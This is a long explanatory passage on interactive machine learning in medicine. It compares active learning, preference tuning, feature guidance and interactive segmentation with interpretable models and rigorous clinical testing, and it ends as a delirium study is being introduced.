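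High entropy doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. A scan may have an entropy of 1.00 because it is too blurred for anyone to read, and the radiologist's label is then a guess. Zhu considers clinicians' attention the scarcest resource in such a system and proposes that the system query them only if the expected improvement justifies the interruption. Medical systems already combine uncertainty with other criteria, such as diversity, so that a radiologist doesn't have to label 20 nearly identical scans. None of this helps with confident errors. To find those, somebody has to look at cases that the algorithm would not have chosen.

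### Preference learning: comparing two options

Clinicians can't express some medical judgements as labels. It's hard to put numbers on the benefit of a smaller tumour and the harm of a month of nausea, but an oncologist may still be able to say which of two treatment plans she prefers. In preference learning, the algorithm shows her pairs of options, she picks one from each pair, and the algorithm uses her choices to estimate how much she values each option.

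Holzinger describes a model in which each option has a true value *f* for the user, called its utility. Her impression of an option is this value plus random noise with a standard deviation of *σ*, because people don't judge the same thing identically every time. The probability that she prefers option *r* to option *c* is

$$P(r \succ c) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(r)-f(c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Holzinger's formula has *r* − *c* in the numerator, meaning the difference in utility. The factor √2 appears because both impressions are noisy. If the utilities differ by 1 and the noise is also 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and *Φ*(0.71) is about 0.76, so the oncologist would choose the better plan about three times out of four. With a difference of 2 she would choose it 92% of the time, and with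 no difference she would choose each plan half the time.

The algorithm uses the formula in reverse, looking for utilities that would make the choices she made probable. If she prefers plan A to plan B and plan B to plan C, it can infer that she probably prefers A to C without showing her that pair. An active version also chooses which pairs to show her. Holzinger describes an algorithm by Brochu and colleagues that picks the comparisons most likely to lead to an option the user values highly, instead of estimating all utilities precisely. He also cites researchers who applied preference-based learning to simulated cancer treatment, where the algorithm received rankings of actions and no numerical reward.

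The formula depends only on the difference between utilities. Two good plans with utilities of 8 and 7 give the same probability of 0.76 as two dangerous ones with utilities of −7 and −8. If the oncologist has to pick one, the algorithm can't learn from her choice that she would reject both. This limitation matters more when the options are medical advice written by a model.

### Tuning image generators and language models on preferences

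Developers now use comparisons to adjust large models that generate text or images. In a popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a clinician sees two outputs for the same input and picks one. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to reduce this loss:

$$-\ln S\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

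The preferred output is *y*⁺ and the rejected one is *y*⁻. The model in training assigns them the probabilities *π<sub>θ</sub>*, and a fixed copy of the original model assigns them *π*<sub>ref</sub>. *S* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve much like *Φ*, and *β* controls how strongly the preferences count. The two models start out identical, so the input to *S* is 0, its value is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With *β* = 1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, *S* rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. The algorithm may adjust a very large number of parameters in response to a single choice by the clinician.

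Bui, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPaint*, applied a related method to artificial pictures of polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors miss 14% to 30% of polyps in screening, and software that helps to find them needs many example images. An image generator can paint polyps into real pictures of the bowel, but a medically wrong polyp would teach the detection software something false. PrefPaint therefore has experts judge the generator's output in the following cycle:

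1. The expert selects a version of the generator and requests a set of sample images.
2. She marks each image with "like" or "dislike" and submits her ratings.
3. The algorithm adjusts the generator to make liked images more probable, which takes up to 20 minutes.
4. The new version appears as a branch on a family tree of models. She can try it on a picture of her own, which takes about 10 seconds, or rate more samples and train it further.

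The generator produces an image by removing noise in many small steps, and the training method, D3PO, applies the preference to those steps. Older methods first trained a separate model to predict the experts' ratings, which required much more computing power. The family tree also lets an expert go back to an earlier version if their ratings made the generator worse.

Three doctors were among the 28 people who rated how realistic the finished images looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The doctors gave PrefPaint's images an average of 3.7 for flat-based polyps and 3.5 for polyps on a stalk, and gave no rival generator an average above 2.1. The other participants, mostly computer science students, gave PrefPaint about 4.4 and 4.3. Bui and colleagues don't report how many doctors supplied the ratings used in training. They also didn't test whether detection software finds more polyps after training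 on these images, which was the reason for making them, so the results don't yet show any benefit to patients.

Clinicians have taught language models on a larger scale. At CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland, 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 realistic patient cases and completed over 12,500 evaluations, about 52 per clinician. The hospital used the cases and evaluations to adapt and assess Llama-3.1-Meditron-3-CHUV, a model with 70 billion parameters. The hospital itself reports that the adapted model improved on 11 qualities, including safety and clarity, and performed about as well as leading commercial models.

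The clinicians made their choices on MOOVE, an online platform that also supplied the data for *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026). That paper analyses 26,804 choices in which more than 700 clinicians picked between two answers without knowing which model had written each. The clinicians also scored answers separately on several qualities, from −2 to +2. Comparing the choices with the safety scores, the paper concludes that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. This is a serious problem for preference tuning, which optimises a model for what clinicians choose. CHUV's separate safety ratings are therefore more informative than a count of how often clinicians preferred its model. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) also concludes that improving an algorithm does not necessarily improve clinical decisions.

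Clinicians also often disagree about which answer is better. For *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians each judged 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions, and all three agreed on only 55.2% of them. If they had chosen at random, they would have all agreed on about 25%. A majority vote yields a single preference for every pair, but it hides that one of the three physicians disagreed with the other two on almost half of the pairs.

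Preference tuning can also borrow from active learning. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes a virtual environment for testing models on psychiatric consultations. Clinicians saw sets of five candidate assessments for which a scoring model had low confidence, and their judgements provided the preferred and rejected outputs for DPO. This saves clinicians from judging cases that the model already handles well, but again they won't see the errors the model makes with high confidence.

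### Feature guidance: choosing what the model may use

A clinician can also teach a model by deciding which facts about a patient it should use. Suppose a model predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. A doctor looks at a list of its features and their weights and notices that one of the largest weights is for the feature recording which clerk registered the patient. She deletes that feature and adds one for whether the patient lives alone. The algorithm retrains the model, and she looks at the new weights and accuracy to decide whether to make further changes.

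A single decision of this kind can affect every patient, whereas a label directly concerns only one. It can also correct a fault that a doctor recognises immediately but the algorithm would need much more data to find. The method suits models with a manageable number of meaningful features. It's less suitable for a neural network that analyses images, because a doctor can't remove a pixel the way she can remove a feature such as the clerk.

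Deleting a feature may not be enough to correct a model. If doctors removed asthma from the pneumonia model described by Caruana and colleagues, the algorithm might learn the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions. The displayed accuracy can also discourage a good correction. The asthma pattern raised the model's score on the old data, so a doctor who trusted that score might put the feature back.

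Holzinger has proposed a more elaborate version for complex models. Software would condense many decision trees into one that an expert can study. The expert could ask what would happen if the cells in a tissue sample were slightly bigger, and then change the network of conditions behind the answer. Holzinger suggests this for future interfaces and has not tested it with doctors.

### Split-and-merge requests: correcting groups of patients

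Clustering has no labels to correct. The algorithm groups patients by similarity, which depends on which measurements it compares and how it combines them. If two patients differ by 3 units on one blood test and by 4 on another, the straight-line distance between them is 5, but the sum of the differences is 7. No formula can determine which tests should count. Holzinger compares this choice to grouping cars in a showroom, where a technician might go by engine size and a mother of three by luggage space.

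The split-and-merge method of Awasthi and colleagues lets the user correct the grouping without defining similarity. For example, an algorithm might sort 60 patients with kidney disease into four groups based on their blood tests. A kidney specialist sees that one group mixes patients with diabetes and patients with an autoimmune disease, so she asks the algorithm to split it. She then sees that two other groups differ only in age and asks the algorithm to merge them. The aim is to reach a grouping she is satisfied with in as few requests as possible.

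Each request is quick to make, and the specialist doesn't have to assign patients one by one. But she has to understand a whole group before she can judge it, which may take much longer than making the request. There is also no known correct grouping to compare hers with. A second specialist might prefer to group the same patients by how fast their kidneys are failing, and both results could be medically sensible. Her satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the groups are real, unless they also predict something she did not use to form them, such as how patients respond to a drug.

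### Clicks and scribbles: correcting the outline of a tumour

Segmentation means marking the exact outline of a structure, such as a tumour, in an image. Doctors need these outlines to plan radiotherapy, and researchers need them to train models. Drawing them by hand is slow because a CT or MRI scan consists of many slices. In interactive segmentation, the model proposes an outline and the doctor corrects it.

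*nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) lets a radiologist outline a tumour by correcting a model's attempts. She draws a loose loop around the tumour on one slice, and the model computes its shape across all slices. If she scrolls through the result and sees that it includes part of a blood vessel, she places a negative click on the vessel to exclude it. The model then recomputes the shape from the scan, her marks and its last attempt, which takes a fifth of a second or less for small structures. She can also mark missed areas with points, boxes or scribbles, and she stops when the outline is good enough.

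The researchers timed this on 12 tumours from radiotherapy scans. Outlining a tumour with nnInteractive took 179 seconds on average, compared with 635 seconds by hand, a saving of 72%. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is F1 calculated over the points of the image, so 1 means perfect overlap. The median Dice score was 0.84 between a specialist's outlines and a resident's, and 0.79 between the specialist's and those made with nnInteractive. The difference was not statistically significant, but 12 tumours could easily be too few to detect a real one.

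The radiologist's marks change the outline, but not the model's parameters. If she corrects the same kind of mistake on 100 patients, nnInteractive will still make it on the next one. It has no learning loop, so by Holzinger's test it isn't interactive machine learning, despite its name. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, distinguishes between correcting the current outline, adapting a model to one image, and training a model, which is the only one of the three that can improve results for later patients.

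RootPainter3D does train such a reusable model. Sporring reports that one physician used it to outline 933 hearts on CT scans while the model learned from the corrections. The last ten hearts took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. This 71% saving is almost the same as nnInteractive's, although only RootPainter3D learned from its user. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but a large time saving does not by itself show that a model has learned from its user.

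Reen, Borkar and Mahapatra (2026) describe a more closely comparable system in *IMVS*. The manuscript predates peer review. The system combines a fixed model, which carries an outline from one slice to the next, with a small model that learns from the doctor's corrections. The doctor checks the outlines as they appear and, when one is wrong, scribbles on the parts to add or remove. The scribbles correct that slice and update the small model, which then helps with later slices and patients.

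Nine residents tried this system and several others on eight collections of scans. These are some of the average times per scan, in minutes:

| Target | By hand, copying from slice to slice | nnInteractive | IMVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumours | 47.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Brain tumours | 35.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Blood vessels in the liver | 61.9 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| All eight collections, one scan each | 240.9 | 24.5 | 23.1 |

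Reen and colleagues describe IMVS as 14.4 times faster than this manual method. The totals of their figures in the last row give a factor of about 10, because the slow vessel scans count for more in a sum. Vessels wind and branch, so the system could follow them reliably for only four to six slices at a time, compared with up to 17 for well-defined organs.

The table also suggests that learning from the residents accounts for little of the saving. nnInteractive doesn't learn from its users, yet it took only 6% longer in total. It had learned from 64,518 scans before the residents used it. Within IMVS, though, learning from the residents cut the corrections needed per scan from 18 to 4 and raised the Dice score from 0.86 to 0.92. Users' corrections may therefore be most valuable when the original model is small or has seen few similar scans, which fits Holzinger's argument about scarce data.

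Many evaluations of such systems simulate the doctor with a program that clicks on the model's errors. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) assumes that a click takes 2 seconds and a box 4 seconds. At that rate, the radiologist in the nnInteractive study could have made about 90 clicks in the 179 seconds spent on each tumour. The radiologist more likely spent much of that time looking and deciding, which a count of clicks leaves out. The ultrasound tests also show that a correct click can make an outline worse. One older model's overlap score fell from 73 to 67 after the first correction, and the model needed more clicks to recover.

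Real users may also click differently from simulated ones. In *A methodology for clinically driven interactive segmentation evaluation*, Esmaeili, Borges and colleagues (2025) found that models perform worse when the pattern or number of prompts differs from training. Some difficulties have more to do with the tool than the model. The eight participants who tested *QuickDraw* (2025), which combines active learning with outline corrections, had trouble adjusting the brush size, though they became much faster on their second attempt.

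### What each method asks of the clinician

The time costs below are not directly comparable, since some are measured times for a whole task and others only describe the work involved.

| Method | Clinician's input | What the algorithm updates | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | A label for each case that the algorithm selects | The model's parameters | One judgement per query, plus retraining |
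| Preference learning | A choice between two options | Estimated utilities of the options | One comparison per pair |
| Preference tuning | A choice between two outputs, or a like or dislike | The parameters of an image generator or language model | Up to 20 minutes of computing per round for Bui and colleagues; about 52 evaluations per clinician at CHUV |
| Feature guidance | Features to add or delete | The features in use and their weights | A review of the feature list in each round |
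| Interactive clustering | A request to split or merge groups | The affected groups | A review of the groups before each request |
| Interactive segmentation with a fixed model | Clicks, scribbles, boxes or loops | The current outline only | 179 seconds per tumour instead of 635, according to Isensee and colleagues |
| Interactive segmentation with a learning loop | Corrections to outlines | The current outline and the model's parameters | 0.5 to 10.7 minutes per scan for Reen and colleagues; 122 seconds per heart instead of 421 at the end of the RootPainter3D study |

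## The case for other remedies: interpretable models and tested black boxes

Interactive learning has two main rivals as a remedy for opaque medical AI. Supporters of interpretable models want hospitals to replace black boxes with models that doctors can understand. Others would keep the black boxes and test them as strictly as drugs are tested. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

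### Rudin's objections to explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. She thinks post-hoc explanations can make a black box look more trustworthy than it is. Her main objection is that an explanation simpler than the black box must differ from it somewhere, and a doctor can't tell whether they differ for a particular patient. If an explanation matched the black box's computation completely, it would itself be a readable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the black box.

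An explanation can also predict the black box's outputs well and still give the wrong reason for them. Rudin's example is models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in her data, so someone could build a fairly accurate "explanation" that bases the prediction on race, even though the original model never used it.

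She criticizes saliency maps for showing which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses that part. In one of her illustrations, the map of evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute. Similarly, a highlighted patch of lung doesn't show a radiologist how the network used that patch.

Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 items. If staff entered each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error, compared with about 5% if the form had only five items.

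### A readable risk score, worked for one patient

Doctors have used simple point scores for decades, and Rudin wants algorithms to produce them from data. The following score, invented for illustration, estimates a patient's risk of falling during a hospital stay.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Fell in the past year | 2 |
| Confused | 2 |
| Aged 80 or over | 1 |
| Takes sleeping tablets | 1 |
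| Walks without help | −1 |

An 83-year-old woman fell last winter and takes sleeping tablets. She isn't confused, and she needs a walking frame. Her score is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A formula converts the score *s* into a risk:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{5-s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{5-4}} \approx 0.27$$

Her risk of falling is therefore about 27%. With a score of 3 it would be 12%, and with a score of 5 it would be 50%.

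A nurse can check this in a few seconds and see what the score leaves out. If the woman started a blood-pressure drug this morning that makes her dizzy, the nurse knows the 27% doesn't account for it and can treat the true risk as higher. With a black box that takes in the whole patient record, the nurse wouldn't know whether the drug had already raised the score. Rudin considers this a general weakness of black boxes, because high-stakes decisions often depend on facts outside the database.

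The points look like a doctor's rule of thumb, but an algorithm can choose them by solving this problem:

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_p \in \{-10,\dots,10\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\right) + \lambda \sum_j \mathbf{1}[b_j \neq 0]$$

There are *n* patients in the data. The value *x<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if patient *i* has feature *j* and 0 otherwise, *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the patient fell and −1 if not, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is the number of points for the feature. One *b* value is a constant that applies to everyone, −5 in the falls score. The first part of the formula grows when patients who fell get low risks or patients who didn't fall get high ones. The second part adds a penalty *λ* for every feature with nonzero points, so a larger *λ* produces a shorter score.

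Whole-number points make the score easy to use, but they make the best score hard to find. Thirty candidate features with 21 permitted values each give about 5 × 10<sup>39</sup> possible scores. Rudin reports that RiskSLIM, an algorithm designed for this problem, finds the best or nearly best score within minutes if the number of features is moderate. One of her collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding features by hand before he used it.

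### Whether readability costs accuracy

Readable models would harm patients if they were much less accurate than black boxes, but Rudin calls it a myth that they are necessarily less accurate. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure. On data from Broward County, Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Performance improved more when her team read the models, found mistakes in the data and corrected them.

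Rudin also gives a reason to expect readable models to be accurate. A test on 1,000 patients that finds an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so many models with quite different forms may look equally accurate. Rudin calls the set of reasonably accurate models the Rashomon set and suspects that it is often large. A large and varied set probably contains at least one model that people can read, although finding it may be difficult.

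Blackman and Veerapen reply that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can at most equal the best model overall. They conclude that requiring explainability always means a performance loss of zero or more. This is correct, but Rudin expects the loss to be zero in many cases. A hospital can also choose only from the models that developers have managed to build from limited data, and a readable one may be the best of those.

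Any loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model therefore has to be measured for each task. Most of the comparisons Rudin describes in detail concern crime, credit and electricity, though she says she has also worked on many medical applications without finding one that needed a black box. In the pneumonia project from the 1990s, neural networks were much more accurate than logistic regression, but that does not show that every interpretable model would do badly.

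### The difficulty with images and free text

Rudin's case is weakest for data without ready-made features, such as images. A scoring system that assigned points to each of a million pixels would be useless even if it were accurate, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. She acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images and that deep learning has brought large gains in accuracy on them.

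For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of its training pictures. To identify a sparrow, for example, it compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. The network computes its output from these similarities, so the output needs no separate explanation. Rudin reports that such networks are harder to train but have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from.

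A medical version might compare a patch of a patient's lung with a patch from an earlier case of pneumonia. The radiologist could see which comparisons affected the result and by how much, but the network learns what "similar" means. The network might treat two patches as similar because the same scanner produced both. The radiologist would then have an accurate account of the last step of the computation without knowing about this shortcut.

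*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reports that inherently interpretable designs remain largely unexplored. Only 18.8% of the studies it covers used any form of explainability, mostly post-hoc heat maps. Models in those studies outlined tumours slightly more accurately, with an average Dice score of 0.916 compared with 0.891 in the other studies, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.498). The comparison is also a weak test of Rudin's claim, because a heat map made afterwards doesn't change the model and so can't make it less accurate.

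Free text raises a similar problem. Rudin's electricity data included written repair tickets, but her team's best models were still short and readable because the team had turned the data into meaningful features. A hospital could do the same by extracting from its letters whether a patient lives alone. But if it uses a large language model to do this, one input to the readable score comes from a black box. A short list of features also could not replace a language model that answers a doctor's open questions.

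### London's case for testing instead of explaining

Blackman and Veerapen identify Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the most often cited opponent of an explainability requirement. In the passages they quote, London argues that medicine has always relied on methods that nobody can fully explain, since its knowledge of the causes of disease is still incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. They use these drugs because they have evidence that patients benefit.

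A plausible explanation can even do harm if it takes the place of testing. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers also had reasons to think beta-carotene might protect smokers from lung cancer, but in a large trial, people who took it with a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer than those who didn't.

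London concludes that a model's accuracy in careful tests should count for more than anyone's ability to explain it. If an opaque model finds 92% of cancers and an interpretable one finds 88%, choosing the interpretable one means missing 40 more cancers for every 1,000 patients who have the disease. He would also limit a model to the task researchers have tested it on. On his reading of the asthma case, the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and the mistake would have been using it to answer a different question.

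The falls score shows how a readable model can mislead. A doctor who sees a point for sleeping tablets might stop them and expect the woman's risk to drop from 27% to 12%. But restless patients may be more likely both to get the tablets and to climb out of bed at night, in which case the point would improve the prediction even if stopping the tablets prevented no falls. A doctor who can't see the points is less likely to make this mistake, though she also can't spot a point that makes no sense.

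London's argument also challenges those who want clinicians to teach models. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London writes that professionals routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods. If so, a clinician who corrects a model may sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Some critics reject post-hoc explanations without sharing Rudin's alternative. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) count Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam among these critics. In 2021, those three called current methods of explaining medical AI a "false hope". Such critics object that these explanations only approximate the model. They also point out that explaining an output doesn't justify it. For example, a map may correctly show that a network based its cancer diagnosis on a certain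 spot in the lung, but the spot could be a scar rather than a tumor.

The evidence partly supports these critics. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, heat maps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found no study that used an explanation method and also thoroughly checked with clinicians whether its explanations were accurate and useful. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that few prospective studies have tested whether explanations improve diagnosis or reduce errors. Hospitals therefore can't assume a benefit, although such studies might still show one.

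### What rigorous testing involves

To treat a model like a drug, a hospital would need evidence of four kinds.

External validation means testing a model on patients from places that supplied none of its training data. Qi and colleagues list a lung-cancer model that had an AUC of 0.955 for predicting one-year survival among 352 patients but had no independent validation group. They also list a colorectal surgery model, developed on 18,403 patients, that had an AUC of 0.79 on 806 patients from a separate clinical group. The lower figure is better evidence because nobody knows how much lower the lung-cancer model's AUC would be on patients from elsewhere.

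Subgroup results show whether an average hides a failure. Suppose a model for skin cancer finds 90% of the cancers in 900 patients with light skin and 60% of those in 100 patients with dark skin. Its overall sensitivity is 87%, which sounds acceptable but is a poor guide to how well the model works for a patient with dark skin. A thorough test would also report results by age, sex, type of scanner and severity of disease.

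Prospective trials use a model on new patients and compare their outcomes with those of patients under standard care. The colorectal model predicts the risk of death within a year of surgery, and doctors used it to adjust care before and after the operation. Of the 194 patients treated this way, 19.1% had complications above a set level of severity, compared with 28.0% under standard care. These complication rates are much closer to what patients need to know than an AUC is. But the study was not randomized, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the improvement.

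Monitoring means repeating the checks while the model is in use. *Real-world data mining meets clinical practice* describes how hospital data changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors began measuring interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation, only some weeks into the pandemic, so an early dataset lacked it. Such changes can alter a model's outputs and what they mean, so the model needs constant maintenance.

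Few medical models have evidence of all four kinds. Qi and colleagues write that much of the research on AI in cancer still relies on past records, single hospitals or carefully selected data. London's position therefore gives hospitals no reason to accept most black boxes available today. It would allow a tested black box, but tests of this quality are slow and expensive.

### How well the comparison with drugs holds up

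Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen object that a drug's effect carries over from a trial to ordinary practice more reliably than a model's accuracy does. Their example is a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. It outperformed expert eye doctors during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't use many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

Another objection is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she is prescribing it, even if she doesn't know how it works. If the trials included few people of her patient's age, she can decide against the drug. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can do the same with a black box by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. They also argue that poor performance at new sites is a fault of the model and its data, which an explanation wouldn't fix.

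Their answer works only for properties that somebody has thought to record, such as age or ethnicity. A doctor could not have learned from a table of patients' ages that the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues could recognise the hospital from the image. A test in Indiana did reveal the problem, so the comparison with drugs is sound as long as testing continues at each new site and hospitals don't treat a single good trial as permanent approval.

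Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations against critics by arguing that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that doctors rely on those reasons anyway. They add that an inexact explanation can be useful if it helps a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs, and they cite an experiment in which explanations helped users do this. They also cite a study in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with heat maps than with the model's output alone.

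This is a good reply to the claim that inexact explanations are worthless, but it doesn't fully answer Rudin's objection that a doctor can't tell when an explanation is wrong. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may not reveal that a model relies on a spurious pattern, which was the main danger in the X-ray cases. They recommend using explanations alongside clinician training and continued checks of the model in use.

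### What interactive learning adds, and what it can't replace

Supporters of iML can point to gaps in both rival remedies. Testing may miss rare cases. If the patients in Michigan's sepsis study had resembled the general population, its 38,455 hospitalisations would have included about two people with CADASIL, far too few to estimate how well a model works for them. A specialist who knows the disease might notice the model's mistake on the first such patient. Tests also rely on past data, whereas a clinician can correct a model when a new treatment or scanner arrives.

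Supporters of interactive machine learning can argue that a readable model may show doctors a fault without giving them a way to repair it. According to *Real-world data mining meets clinical practice*, an explainable model solves only half the problem, because doctors also need a way to put their own knowledge into it. At present they can usually do so only at a technical level they find uncomfortable.

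Critics can reply that a taught model needs all the same tests. The specialist's correction may help the next CADASIL patient but harm a hundred people with ordinary strokes, and only a test on both groups would show this. Each update also changes the model slightly, so last month's test results may no longer apply. Someone has to repeat at least part of the testing or show that the update was too small to matter. A model that never changes is easier to test but can't adapt.

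Having clinicians teach a model also does not settle the dispute about opacity. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many authors treat an unexplainable model as if it had to make decisions alone. A hospital can put a clinician in the decision loop of a readable model or a black box, and she can teach either kind, so her presence is not an alternative to making the model readable.

### Combining the remedies

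A hospital can combine these remedies. For the falls score, an algorithm could propose the points from past records, and nurses could review them. They might notice that the score ignores whether patients are attached to a drip and could trip over the tubing, and ask for that feature to be added. The algorithm would recalculate the points and show the nurses the result. Researchers would then freeze the score, test it at other hospitals and monitor how many patients fall, to find out whether adding knowledge that the records lacked had helped.

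Scans need a different combination. A neural network could outline a tumour, a radiologist could correct the outline, and a readable score could combine the tumour's volume with the patient's age and blood tests. The network would remain opaque, but the radiologist could check its output against the scan. This works only if the black box produces output that a doctor can verify, which the deep network behind DeGrave and colleagues' logistic regression did not.

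Clinicians can also improve a model without a learning loop. Researchers in Modena, Italy, wanted to predict which COVID-19 patients would develop respiratory failure the next day, but only 30% of their examples were positive. On clinical advice, they predicted failure within two days instead, which raised the share to 44% and which the doctors also considered safer. This took one conversation before training, so any benefit claimed for repeated teaching should be compared with the benefit of good advice at the start.

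Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This could help hospitals choose between the two. A hospital would have little reason to accept a black box if an interpretable model did as well, and if the interpretable model did much worse, the hospital would know how much accuracy its patients would lose by using it. Rudin also suggests a stricter rule that would forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

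### The disputed questions

Much of the disagreement between supporters of iML and their critics depends on five questions of fact.

1. **Does teaching by clinicians produce better models?** Holzinger expects it to help where data are scarce. If London is right about clinicians' overconfidence, their corrections may also add errors, and a fair test has to compare teaching with automatic training on similar data.
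2. **Does correcting a model's explanations make it less opaque?** If an explanation doesn't match the computation, a doctor may improve the explanation while the model keeps using the same shortcut.
3. **Does a clinician in the decision loop catch the model's errors?** A hospital that relies on her to stop bad advice needs to know how often she notices it, and how often she overrides good advice.
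4. **Do clinicians trust such systems, and is the trust deserved?** Doctors who have taught a model or read its explanations may trust it more, whether or not it has become more accurate.
5. **Can clinicians keep teaching a model after it is in use?** The claim that iML can adapt to change depends on doctors having the time to correct the model, and on somebody testing the new versions.

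## Does teaching by clinicians produce better models?

Holzinger conceded in 2016 that there was little quantitative evidence for iML, and partly blamed the difficulty of repeating experiments with human teachers. He added that automatic methods may dominate research because researchers can evaluate and publish them faster. Drug researchers can't repeat a trial with identical patients either, so they randomly assign many patients to each treatment. iML researchers could do the same with clinicians, which makes replication a less serious problem than it sounds.

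Several groups have since measured how much human guidance improves a model. Most of the gains they report are small or hard to attribute to the teaching, and the teachers were often students, simulated experts or clinicians who gave advice only once.

### Students guiding artificial ants

Holzinger and six co-authors published an experiment of their own in 2019. It used the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every point on a map once. With 20 points there are already about 61 quadrillion possible trips, so a computer can't simply check them all. The researchers used ant colony optimisation, a method that imitates how ants find short paths by leaving a scent, called pheromone, for others to follow:

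1. Every connection between two points starts with the same amount of pheromone.
2. Each artificial ant builds a complete round trip, favouring connections that are short or have a lot of pheromone.
3. The algorithm adds pheromone to the connections in the best trip, which makes later ants more likely to use them.
4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 and keeps the shortest trip it finds.

People took part through a computer game called Traveling Snakesman, in which the player steers a snake to eat all the apples, which are the points on the map, as fast as possible. Each time the snake ate an apple, the program multiplied the pheromone by five on the connection the snake had just travelled, and the ants made five more rounds of trips.

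For example, suppose an ant can go to apple A or apple B, which is twice as far away. With equal pheromone and the experiment's settings, the standard formula gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. If a player has just travelled to B, doubling the pheromone on that route raises B's probability to 33%, and multiplying it by five raises it to 56%. The researchers tried doubling first and found no significant effect. They tested several other values and settled on five, because larger boosts made players' mistakes too damaging.

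In the experiment, 26 students played 95 games on three maps. For each game, the researchers also ran the algorithm once without a player. The average route was about 2.5% shorter with a player on the first map, 1.2% on the second and 2.3% on the third, and all three differences were statistically significant. The researchers also report improvements of 0.14, 0.10 and 0.08, but they calculated these after rescaling the distances to run from 0 to 1, so they aren't percentage reductions in route length. The students' own routes were longer than those the algorithm found with their help, so the gain came from combining the two.

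This experiment supports Holzinger's claim that human hints can improve a search that is too large for a computer to complete. It is much weaker evidence about medical models. No clinician took part, and it used no medical data. The algorithm looks for a route on one map and learns nothing it could apply to a new one, whereas a diagnostic model has to work on new patients. The students also didn't know they were changing the pheromone, so they were not teachers in Knox's sense.

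The comparison may also have favoured the human side. The researchers adjusted the size of the boost until it worked, while the automatic version ran with preset values. A stricter test would have replaced the student with a simple program that always steers the snake to the nearest remaining apple. If that program had shortened the routes as much, the gain would have come from having a second source of hints, whether or not it was human. Ant colony algorithms are also weaker than specialised programs, which can find provably shortest routes through thousands of points.

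### Physicians choosing features for a delirium model

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to Holzinger's proposal in *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?* Delirium, a sudden state of confusion, affects up to half of elderly hospital patients, and staff often miss it. The researchers used records of 3,862 admissions to six Toronto hospitals, about a quarter of which involved delirium.

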